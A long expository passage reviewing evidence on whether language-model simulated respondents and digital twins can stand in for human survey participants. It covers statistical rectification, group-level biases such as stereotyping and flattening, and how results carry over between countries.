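$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-\lambda\hat y)}{n}$$

The first term almost disappears when the simulated population is large. The second depends on how well the model predicts which individuals will say yes, not on the size of its bias. A model that is 23 points too high for everybody is therefore easy to correct, but a model that is right on average adds only noise if its predictions don't distinguish willing people from unwilling ones.

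In the vaccine example, the interviews alone have a standard error of 3.5 points. Suppose the model gives a yes or no for each person in a simulated population of 10,000. If the correlation between real and simulated answers is 0.5, the corrected estimate is slightly better, with a standard error of 3.3 points. If the correlation is only 0.2, the standard error rises to 4.1 points, and the researcher would do better to use the interviews alone. In this example, the correction reduces the standard error only if the correlation is above about 0.42.

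A well-chosen weight avoids most of this damage by giving a poor model little influence. With the best weight and a very large simulated population, the variance is $(1-\rho^2)$ times that of the interviews alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. A correlation of 0.35 makes 100 interviews as informative as 114. Halving the number of interviews without losing precision would require a correlation of about 0.71. Researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same small sample, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed answers, the correction therefore helps only above a certain sample size, and always makes the estimate worse when the correlation is zero.

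### Results from NHANES and South Korea

In a study that appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on NHANES, a US health survey in which about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours. They wanted to estimate the average daily energy intake, which was 1,766 kilocalories. They tried four ways of simulating answers and corrected each with real answers from 100 people, choosing the weight that minimised the estimated variance. The last column shows how many extra interviews the simulation was worth.

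| Source of the simulated answers | Error before correction | Error after correction | Extra interviews per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 88.1% | 1.8% | 6.1 |
| Personas that include earlier answers | 82.1% | 4.0% | 14.2 |
| Model fine-tuned on earlier NHANES answers | 7.0% | 3.3% | 2.8 |
| Model fine-tuned on other opinion surveys | 180.8% | 3.2% | 1.3 |

Most of the drop from 88.1% to 1.8% comes from the 100 interviews. A random sample of 100 people is right on average without a model, and the weight on the simulated answers averaged only 0.15. The last column better measures what the simulation added, which was the equivalent of 14 more interviews at most. On two opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, it added the equivalent of six interviews at most. When the researchers fixed the weight at 1 on NHANES, as in the vaccine example, the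 results were less precise than the interviews alone, by the equivalent of losing 33 to 73 of every 100 interviews.

All four models in this study were small. Better ones might predict individuals more accurately, but no model can use demographics to tell apart people who share the same ones. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, a presentation based on the same study, points out that women of the same age group, weight range and ethnicity, and not on a special diet, reported eating anywhere from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories.

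Researchers who have more human answers can use some for fine-tuning and the rest for correction. With 1,000 answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. The two sets must contain different people, because a model will reproduce answers it saw in training. Its error on those answers will look like zero, so they can't be used for correction.

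Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested rectification outside the US, on a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 respondents rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers used 74 people as the small sample and tried to recover the answers of the rest. The real average for the false claims was 2.04. The most biased simulation gave 1.77, and correction moved it to 2.12. The three other prompting methods gave 2.01, 2.02 and 2.06, and correction moved them further from the real average, to 2.11 or 2.12. Since all four corrected averages were nearly the same, they probably reflect the average of the 74 people much more than the simulated answers. A sample that small can easily have a larger error than a good simulation, but a researcher without the full survey can't know that the simulation is good.

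Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 74 people worked better when the model chose directly among the answer options than when it wrote out its answer. The version that chose directly came closest to the real spread of answers. Its correlation with how well individuals told true claims from false ones was 0.37, the highest of any method, but by the formula above that would save only about 14% of interviews. Choi and colleagues also measured how closely the simulated links between people's traits and their judgement matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.85 overall but lower for some groups, including 0.40 for conservatives. The figure for conservatives is very uncertain because the test included only 215 of them.

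### Using one country's correction in another

A correction measured in one country can make the estimate for another country worse. In the earlier vaccine example, the model overstated acceptance by about 23 points. In a second country, the true figure is 65% and the model gives 70%, which is only 5 points too high. If a researcher with no interviews there applies the first country's correction, the estimate becomes 70 − 23 = 47%. That is 18 points too low, more than three times the uncorrected error.

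The first country's data could not have shown the researcher that the borrowed correction was wrong, and conducting 20,000 interviews there instead of 200 would not have fixed it. The same applies to a correction borrowed from another question or year, because rectification only guarantees an unbiased result for the population and question that the small sample covers.

Even within one country, a national correction can be wrong for some groups. Krsteski and colleagues checked seven groups on NHANES after a national correction to the fine-tuned model. The error fell for six groups, with men's dropping from 13.9% to 8.7%, but women's rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A single adjustment will help groups whose bias resembles the national average and may harm the others.

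Rectification also corrects only the estimate. The simulated answers remain as biased as before, so rectification doesn't help a team that asks the same simulated respondents follow-up questions or uses them to populate a generative agent society.

### Which questions suit a digital twin

Users also need to know in advance which questions a simulation is likely to get right. The Dutch study by Jia and colleagues, the most detailed on this, found that its digital twins were much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers than at predicting individuals' answers. On the repeated core questionnaires, with GPT-5.4, the square root of the JSD fell from 0.53 with no information about the person to 0.31 with the fullest persona, while the share of individual answers the twins matched rose by only about five percentage points.

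The twins matched the real distributions most closely on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. People's answers on these subjects are fairly stable or follow from their circumstances. Results were worse for social integration, leisure and personality, which depend more on experiences that a persona doesn't include. Accuracy was similar across sexes, age groups and types of household.

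The best predictor of a twin's accuracy was how much real people's answers varied. Twins did well when a question had few options and most people gave the same answer, and they did badly with people whose answers were unusual. This limits their usefulness, since a survey is most informative when the researcher doesn't already know what most people will say. Jia and colleagues also found that a program given only the form of the question and the respondent's background could correctly predict 68.5% of the time whether a twin's answer would be right. A survey team could use such a program to decide which questions most need real respondents.

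The twins failed to reproduce the real respondents' groups of like-minded people. The researchers clustered the real respondents by their answers, did the same for the twins, and compared the results on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the twins scored 0, and the best scored 0.13. A campaign that used them to divide voters into types would get types that poorly match the real ones, even if the national percentages were about right.

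These results may slightly overstate how well the method works, because Jia and colleagues favoured panel members who had answered many questions. Most countries also lack a panel comparable to LISS from which to build twins.

### Does it still replace a survey?

One objection to all of these methods is that they need a local survey, which simulations were supposed to make unnecessary. This is strictly true of rectification, because the researcher must ask a random sample of the population the exact question. Finding that sample, translating the questionnaire and training interviewers cost about the same for 100 people as for 114.

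Supporters reply that the methods need less local data than a full survey. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* has the largest reported saving. Its fine-tuning method trains a model on how answers change from one background to another, as well as on the answers themselves, and reduced the amount of real data needed by 53% to 69% on five public surveys. That is far more than the NHANES result, but the two figures aren't comparable because the larger one is based on how closely a trained model matches known distributions, whereas rectification also estimates how wrong a result might be when the answer is unknown.

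The reply is more convincing when researchers can use the same data many times. Abels and colleagues built their personas from interviews that the WVS had already conducted, and anyone can put new questions to those personas at little cost. Fine-tuned models have the same advantage. But checking the answer to a new question still requires asking some real people, which means running another small survey. Abels and colleagues say that simulated answers shouldn't replace public consultation or inform high-stakes decisions.

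Simulated respondents can also make a real survey cheaper, even when none of their answers are included in the results. Gligorić, who puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000, suggests using them in pilot studies and to decide whom to interview, so that more of the budget goes to people for whom the model's predictions are least certain.

Reducing the number of interviews is hardest for small groups. A national sample of 200 might include only 20 people from a minority region, and a percentage based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points. If the model predicts individuals there as weakly as it did in the NHANES and Korean tests, rectification would reduce that margin by only a point or two. To get reliable figures for the region, researchers still have to interview many more people there.

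## The case against using simulated respondents in place of people

Sceptics also find many of the largest errors in small groups. Their main evidence comes from the United States and Canada. Supporters' best results are American too, and language models are trained on a lot of American text, so if simulated respondents can't replace Americans, they are unlikely to do better elsewhere.

### Totals that hide errors in groups

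In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested digital twins against high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to one chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

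A simulation can turn a majority view into a unanimous one if it gives every persona the most likely answer for its group. Suppose 65% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. In the simulation, everyone in the first group will support it and nobody in the second will, so a 20-point difference becomes a 100-point difference.

The polling company Verasight has published more detailed figures, though it sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to find fault with simulations. (Pew also has a stake, since it holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public.) Verasight's first test, reported in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), used 1,500 real respondents. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received each person's demographics and party and predicted their answers to three questions. It was about four points off on approval of President Trump,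 only slightly worse than a second real poll might be. But the errors within groups averaged 10 points, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, and reached 30 points in the smallest groups. The model also wrongly predicted that about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him.

One of the three questions was whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes, a topic pollsters rarely ask about. On that question, the model put the wrong side in the lead, exaggerated support for both sides and produced almost no "don't know" answers. A later test covered 52 questions, mostly on non-political subjects such as health care, education and technology. With GPT-5.2, the average error was 14.5 points.

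Verasight then tried to build the best simulated poll it could. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, called the system THESEUS. It works in several steps:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from census records, with their age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. Use statistical models of about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits.
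3. Give the whole profile to GPT-5.4 and ask how likely the person is to choose each answer to 16 questions.
4. Weight the results so that the sample matches the population in demographics and political attitudes.

Morris and colleagues call these agents digital twins, but the political views in their profiles are predictions rather than the real person's answers. The table shows THESEUS's average error in percentage points.

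| Question or group | Average error |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate to support for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions, everyone | 6.6 |
| All 16 questions, independents | 10.4 |
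| All 16 questions, Republicans | 11.7 |
| All 16 questions, Democrats | 13.8 |

The first two results are about as good as those of a real poll of 1,000 people. But simulation is least needed for these questions, because party and past vote almost determine the answers and pollsters ask both questions all the time. The Venezuela question was about events after GPT-5.4's training text ended, so the model had no information about them.

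A larger simulated sample barely reduces the error. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 agents to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real random sample, ten times as many people would cut the sampling error by about two-thirds. A company that advertises a poll of 100,000 simulated people is therefore offering little more accuracy than a poll of 1,000 would, although the larger number makes the result look more precise.

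The errors by party came from flattening, with simulated Republicans not conservative enough and simulated Democrats not liberal enough. Pew found the opposite for demographic groups. The personas may partly explain the flattening. Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models. Unless something links those predictions, the sample will contain too many unlikely combinations, as Sun and colleagues' random draws did.

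Morris and colleagues estimate that the predicted attitudes account for about 3.6 points of the total error and the language model for the other 3.0. Subtracting the 3.6 points from the total is too simple, because they measure how far the predicted attitudes were from the real ones, and the effect of a wrong attitude on the poll depends on the question. A wrong party label will affect an answer about Trump much more than one about Venezuela. Still, the test shows that not all of the error in a simulated poll comes from the language model.

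### Relations between answers

Researchers often want to know how opinions relate to people's circumstances, such as whether churchgoers are warmer towards the police than other people of the same age and party. They usually use a regression, which estimates how much a survey answer changes with one trait while the others stay the same. Each estimate is called a coefficient.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) tested whether a simulation gives the same regression coefficients as a real survey. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo was told to answer as respondents from the American National Election Studies and rate how they felt about social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones. But 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the real data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So in about 15% of all cases,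 a researcher would have concluded that a trait makes people warmer towards a group when it makes them colder, or the reverse.

The simulated ratings also varied too little. This makes results look more certain than they are, because the margin of error depends on how much individual answers vary. Suppose the average ratings of two groups of 500 people differ by two points on the 0–100 scale. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.1 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 10, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points and the same gap looks like a clear finding.

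Argyle and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with the older GPT-3, but they gave the model eleven of each person's real answers. They also averaged their results over many pairs of questions, and such an average can be about right even when many individual coefficients are wrong.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and results from it are weak evidence about current models, but more recent work suggests that the problem has lasted. In February 2026, Barrie and Cerina reported that relations between attitudes still came out wrong in a comparison of 28 models on 52 attitude questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes simulated answers that fit together too neatly and cover too narrow a range. Real people are less consistent. Someone may want lower taxes and more spending on hospitals, or go to church every week and support abortion rights. A simulation that leaves out such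 people makes public opinion look more organised than it is.

*Plausible but Not Valid* also describes a useful check, which is to change only one demographic detail in a persona and see whether the answer changes. The models reacted to every detail they received, even where the human data showed no such effect. A team that uses simulated people to look for bias in another system could therefore wrongly declare that system fair, based on demographic effects that real people don't show.

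### When a simple guess does better

Simulated respondents can be less accurate than a guess that uses no information about the group they represent. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the US and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' answers for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment were less accurate than simply assuming that every group gives the survey's average answer.

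A guess that ignores education can be more accurate than a model that accounts for it. Suppose 65% of graduates and 57% of everyone else support a policy, for a national average of 60%. Guessing 60% for both groups gives errors of 5 and 3 points. A model that predicts 72% and 50% is off by 7 points for each. The model correctly predicts that graduates are more supportive, but its errors are larger because it makes the gap between the groups almost three times its actual size.

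The guess has one advantage over the models: it starts from the correct national average. Some of the models' extra error may therefore come from getting that average wrong rather than from misjudging the groups. Someone without a survey can't use this guess. But Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and knowing the correct national average wouldn't fix that.

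The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Government departments and health services often need information about these people most. Some of them are also hard to reach with surveys, which makes simulating them especially tempting.

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison for individuals. They gave four language models the age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party of people from the GSS, and scored the models on ten attitude questions. They gave the same information to simple statistical methods trained on other GSS respondents. The table shows how often each method matched the person's real answer, using the better of two prompts for each language model.

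| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62.2% |
| Lookup table of answers by demographics | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9% |

Logistic regression is a standard method that estimates how each trait changes the probability of an answer, while a random forest combines many simple decision rules. For each question, Chen and colleagues tested the models on only about 100 people, so differences of a point or two between the models and the lookup table may be chance. The result is still awkward for anyone selling predictions of individuals. Three of the four language models roughly matched a table that anyone could make in a spreadsheet, and none matched a regression. (Supporters could reasonably call a tie impressive, since the language models had no real answers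 to the same question.)

The models tended to make an error that Chen and colleagues call stereotyping. Among real Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. In the simulated answers, they explained 60–69%. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5% and the highest simulated figure was about 67%. Simulation can therefore make people's views of banks seem fairly easy to guess from their politics, when in reality this is almost impossible.

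A figure like 67% can arise because the simulated groups are too far apart or because the people within each group are too much alike. Both seem to have happened. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between groups directly and found it two to four times too large. They also tested whether a marketing or policy team could use the models to find the group most in favour of something. In half of the American cases, the team would have chosen the wrong group.

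Using a more capable model didn't reduce the stereotyping. When the models had to give a single answer, the median excess in the variation explained was 2.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, and 8.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking for probabilities instead, which improves the national totals, raised Sonnet's excess to 10.4 points.

### Errors in both directions

Studies disagree on whether simulations exaggerate or understate differences between groups. Chen and colleagues and Pew found that they exaggerate them, Verasight found that they understate differences between parties, and Ratto found both, depending on the topic. Because the error isn't consistent, researchers can't rely on shrinking every difference to get reasonable results.

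The studies also disagree about which kinds of questions models get wrong. *Necessary for What?* (2026), another American study, found that models preserved group differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most of all for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto's results were nearly the opposite on some questions. The models erased differences in access to services and other everyday experiences, and sharpened differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Different questions, prompts and models could all explain this. Ratto also sometimes found that two models distorted the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model could make another's results worse.

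The groups with the largest errors also vary from study to study. Pew found unusually large errors for Republicans, but Bickley noted that GPT-4 had predicted the results of experiments somewhat better for Republican samples. In Verasight's first test, the average error for Black and Hispanic respondents was about 15 points. In THESEUS, most errors by race were in the high single digits, and those by party were larger. If a simulation was accurate for Black adults last year, with another model and other questions, a buyer can't assume it will be accurate for them now.

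### Richer personas

Supporters can reply that most of these tests used personas with little detail, and that a digital twin built from hundreds of a person's own answers should do better. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested this in 19 new preregistered studies with both real people and their twins, which were built from the Twin-2K-500 data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

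The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the people they represented. They were also only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person. The researchers identified five distortions:

- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers follow their demographic and other traits more closely than real people's answers do.
- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins differ too little from one another.
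- **Representation bias.** Twins are more accurate for some people than for others, and do better for those with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- **Ideological bias.** The twins lean towards certain views regardless of what their human counterparts think.
- **Hyper-rationality.** The twins know more and reason more carefully than the real people.

A correlation of 0.20 is very low for a method meant to represent particular people. By the rectification formula in the previous section, simulated answers with that correlation would make 100 real interviews about as informative as 104. Yet in *Synthetic Personalities*, twins built from the same data were 88% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers, and Park and colleagues' well-known figure is 85%. These results conflict less than they seem to, because accuracy includes correct guesses of the majority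 answer, while the correlation measures only how well the twins predict differences between people. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a twin that always gives that answer will be right 80% of the time without distinguishing anyone from anyone else.

The new studies were also harder than many earlier tests because their questions covered topics the original questionnaire hadn't. Park and colleagues' agents were given interviews that often contained the answer or a strong clue to it. Companies will usually want to ask their twins about a new product or proposal, which is closer to what the new studies tested.

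Adding information can make the answers worse. Verasight's second test, *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, switched to GPT-5 and added each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The predictions for Congress improved, those for Trump's approval got worse, and those for immigration remained badly wrong. Morris and colleagues explain this by comparing the model with an ordinary regression, which uses survey data to estimate how much weight to give each fact about a person. A language model has to infer the weights from text, and may give a tariff opinion far too much weight.

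### The argument from identity

Some sceptics think better accuracy wouldn't fully solve the problem. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that the usual way of training language models makes them bad at representing people whose social identity matters to the question.

Wang and colleagues first argue that models learn from internet text that mostly doesn't state its writer's race, sex or disability. A passage about blindness, for example, may well have been written by a sighted person imagining what it is like. A model that answers as a blind woman therefore draws on what outsiders say about blind people as well as on what blind people say about themselves. Wang and colleagues call the result misportrayal. To test for it, they compared the models' answers with those of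 group members and those of outsiders imagining themselves in the group. For a number of groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' answers.

The second argument is that training teaches a model to give high probability to likely text, which favours the most common view in a group over less common ones. If most immigrants in a country support easier immigration but a quarter oppose it, simulated immigrants may all support it. Wang and colleagues call this flattening, meaning a loss of variety within a group. It can occur together with caricature, as in Chen and colleagues' results, because a group whose members all agree also looks very different from other groups.

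"Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups" argues that a prompt such as "answer as a Black woman" treats identity as what determines a person's opinions. Even when the answer is plausible, the researcher has assumed that race and sex are what matter. The paper connects this problem to a long history of others speaking for marginalised groups and dismissing what members of those groups said about their own lives. Altogether, its studies covered four models and 16 identities, with 3,200 human participants.

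The first two arguments are predictions about how models behave, so better methods could weaken them. Training on the full distribution of survey answers, as Cao and colleagues did, penalises a model for ignoring minority views. An interview-based twin also relies less on what outsiders have written about a group. Wang and colleagues found that some changes to the prompt, such as using a name associated with a group instead of naming the group, reduced the problems without removing them. They accept that simulation may be justified when taking part would harm real people, or when it supplements human participants without replacing them.

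Better data does less to answer the moral argument. A person who takes part in a survey can say something nobody expected, refuse to answer, or object to the question. A simulated person can't do any of this on the real person's behalf. Ordinary surveys also leave out nearly everyone, but the 1,000 people who answer for a whole country come from its population, and any member of it could have been among them.

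*AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the forecaster Nate Silver's site, argues that simulations can't replace polls, whatever their cost, speed or accuracy. Its reason is that a poll collects new information from the public, while a simulation uses existing information to predict what the public would say. This goes too far, because many customers want a number that is close enough and don't care where it came from. The argument is strongest when opinion has changed for reasons that aren't in the model's data, as with THESEUS and Venezuela.

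### How well the supporters' replies hold up

Supporters often blame the failures on old models. That is a fair response to Bisbee and colleagues' results with ChatGPT 3.5, but a weaker one to the tests with GPT-5.4 or Ratto's tests with three leading models. In Park and colleagues' own revision, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 helped detailed twins much more than demographic personas, so newer models may do little for the cheapest simulations.

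This also limits how far the sceptics' results extend. Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to demographic prompting, not richer personas or fine-tuning. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* did test rich personas, but in 2025, with models older than Opus 5.5. Rerunning its 19 studies with a current model would be a good test of the supporters' reply, and the human answers needed for comparison already exist.

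Better prompts do help. Verasight's largest improvement came from having the model reason about a persona's party, ideology, past vote and news habits before answering, which lowered THESEUS's average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. On difficult questions, it also helped to ask the model for a separate estimate of national opinion and move the simulated answers halfway towards it. But that correction comes from the model's direct estimate, so a team that needs only national results could ask for the estimate and skip the simulated people. The simulated people would still be needed for results by group, where the errors are largest.

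The best reply to this case is that simulated respondents have narrower uses than replacing a survey. The results above don't test whether a model can predict which of two messages will persuade more people, and researchers can still use a biased simulation to find confusing questions before real people see them. Gallup, one of the oldest American polling companies, is testing interview-based agents from Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers behind the method. Gallup says it wants to learn whether such tools can "deepen, not replace" its understanding of people. It is checking Simile's method independently, using data from probability samples, in which people are invited at random.

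Election polling is a much less promising use, even though it suits the models' knowledge of party politics. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that simulated surveys missed the margin by 8.3 points across 14 Senate races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. For a question like Trump's approval, where THESEUS was about as accurate as a new poll, a user can already look up an average of real polls. Simulation would save the most money on new questions and hard-to-reach groups, where the North American tests found the largest errors.

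## Do personas tested in one country work in another?

The largest errors that sceptics cite came from tests in the United States and Canada, so a poor result in Seoul or Dhaka doesn't by itself show that personas work less well in other countries. The same personas might have done just as badly in Chicago. To measure the generalisation gap between two countries, researchers must test both with the same method and questions, and few have done this. Most of the evidence from outside the West comes from studies of one country, and these measure different things, from national averages to how convincing an answer seems to a reader. Their scores therefore don't show which country is hardest to simulate.

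### Average answers in several countries

The most direct comparison is *Beyond WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), published in 2025. The researchers surveyed people in the US, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates about sustainability, financial literacy and women's work. GPT-4 then answered the same questions as personas matched to the participants on age, gender, nationality, education, employment and some psychological traits. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries, but they tended to follow the real answers less closely outside the US.

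Strategy&'s *Generative AI to augment behavioral research*, a report adapted from that study, compares real and simulated averages across 43 measures. The correlation between them was 0.86 in the US, 0.75 in the Emirates and 0.65 in Saudi Arabia. Squared, these correlations mean that the simulation accounted for 74% of the variation between measures in the US and 42% in Saudi Arabia. Several of the researchers work at Strategy&, a consultancy in the PwC network.

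We can roughly check whether that difference is due to chance by treating the 43 measures as a random sample of everything the researchers could have asked. On that assumption, the gap between the US and Saudi Arabia is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap between the US and the Emirates is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

A correlation across questions is also a weak test of local knowledge. Some statements are popular almost everywhere, so a model with no information about Saudi Arabia could get a fairly high correlation by predicting high agreement with them. A useful comparison would be to use the real American averages to predict the Saudi ones. If those also correlated at 0.65, GPT-4 would be no better than an American survey at predicting Saudi opinion.

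The direction of the errors also differed between countries. Simulated Americans were more willing than real ones to pay higher prices to protect the environment, but in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, real people were more supportive than simulated ones. A correction measured in the US would therefore lower a Saudi estimate that was already too low. This is worse than the invented vaccine example earlier, where the borrowed correction at least moved the estimate in the right direction.

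The survey included experiments on changing behaviour, such as encouraging people to offset their carbon emissions. GPT-4 estimated the rough size of the effects fairly well, but it couldn't consistently predict which interventions would have a statistically significant effect. Strategy& recommends using simulated participants for early testing in the region and real ones for later stages.

More favourable evidence comes from the same region. *Synthetic Policymaking* simulated views on existing and proposed policies in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with several models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. The simulated answers closely matched the real ones in whether people leaned for or against a policy and in which policies they preferred. Even a generic description of the country predicted support well. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5, and every model's answers covered too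 narrow a range. The study shows that simulations can rank policies by popularity in these three Gulf countries, but it didn't test whether they do so as well as in the US.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) made a much wider comparison, this time of individuals, in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*. They gave four models profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and compared the predictions with what those people had reported about their own lives. MIT Media Lab, where part of the team works, says the models reproduced broad patterns of life satisfaction around the world but had deep structural biases. Predictions were better for Western and English-speaking countries. This is evidence of a gap between countries, though only for well-being.

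### Ranking 30 countries

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) applied the same method to all 30 countries in the eleventh round of the European Social Survey. Its author, Chuyao Wang, had no part in the study of identity groups in the previous section. Two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 42 questions in the role of 685 real respondents from each country, on subjects including trust in institutions, immigration, health and religion. For each question, Wang compared the 30 simulated national averages with the 30 real ones.

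When the persona gave only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03, so the simulated order of countries was essentially unrelated to the real one. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Richer profiles, which could include education, income and political orientation, didn't consistently raise it further. Nearly all of the difference between simulated countries therefore came from what the model associates with the country's name. Wang calls this a country-level assumption because adding detail about the person doesn't change it.

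This is a problem for Strategy&'s suggestion to consider leaving a non-Western country out of the prompt to avoid the model's biases about it. Doing so might remove a bias about Saudi Arabia, but on Wang's evidence it would also remove almost everything that lets the model tell one country from another.

Wang also predicted each country's level without a language model, by averaging its neighbours' real survey results. This average came closer to the true level than any version of the simulation, and ranked the countries about as well. So if a country has no survey but its neighbours do, a researcher would do better to use the neighbours' results, though this helps less where the whole region lacks surveys. Both language models are small and old, and a current one might be more accurate than the neighbours' average, but anyone who sells simulations of unsurveyed countries ought to show that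 theirs is.

Some of the errors came from how the prompt presented the answer scale, not from culture. Suppose a question runs from 1, "agree strongly", to 5, "disagree strongly", but the prompt gives only the numbers. If the model takes 5 to mean strong agreement, the country that agrees most will come out last. This happened on some of Wang's questions, and stating the ends of the scale in words stopped it. A researcher who saw only the reversed ranking might have concluded that the model misunderstood the countries.

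The simulation was nearly useless for predicting individuals' answers in every condition. Wang had enough data to detect a correlation as low as 0.02 when pooling countries and questions, so the sample was large enough to find any relationship of practical value. The countries with the most accurate simulated averages also weren't the ones with the most accurate individual predictions.

Wang's review of earlier work describes a similar advantage for Western countries. In 2024, for instance, Qu and Wang compared real and simulated answers to one environmental question in six countries and found closer agreement in Western, English-speaking and developed ones. A single question is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with those from the Gulf and from the study of well-being.

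### Whether the persona adds anything

Researchers should check that personas make a difference in one country before asking whether they work in another. Taday Morocho and colleagues checked this for American respondents to the World Values Survey, using 31 questions and more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. The persona made no statistically significant difference overall for either of the two small models they tested.

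The overall change was small, and the persona barely mattered on most questions, but it had larger effects on a few. On confidence in the United Nations, for example, it helped both models choose the right answer more often. The biggest shifts tended to be in the smallest groups of people, where a few answers can change the result.

Every respondent in that test was American, so it can't show a generalisation gap. But without such a control, a failure abroad is hard to interpret. If a persona adds nothing in either Ohio or Egypt, it had no benefit to transfer. The 31 questions come from a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who compared simulated and real answers in Egypt and the United States, in Arabic and English. Repeating the control on the Egyptian respondents would test whether any benefit from the personas transfers.

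### Shares of opinion in South Korea

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in a single country outside the West in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They used 640 Korean personas, each with a written life story, spread evenly across sex, age, education and region. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. Four questions came from the Korea Environment Institute's 2025 survey of 3,008 people, and four from a government survey of 2,800 people on the country's low birth rate.

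The table gives the percentage who chose the first position in each pair. The simulated answers are from GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model.

| Question | Real Koreans | Full persona | Demographics only | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Stronger penalties over voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 38 | 18 |
| Adapting to climate change over switching energy sources | 70 | 97 | 89 | 1 |
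| Solar and wind over recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 76 | 100 |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More childcare over a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 90 | 100 |
| Tax breaks over cash for families | 56 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Easier housing loans over reserved homes for families | 53 | 98 | 97 | 49 |
| Average error in percentage points | – | 31 | 30 | 41 |

Here the persona did help, since four demographic facts reduced the average error from 41 points to 30. The life story added nothing to that. Merely telling the model that it was a Korean citizen gave an error of 39 points, so the country's name was worth much less than in Wang's test. (The two tests measure different things. A country's name can put 30 countries in a better order while leaving every one of them at the wrong level.)

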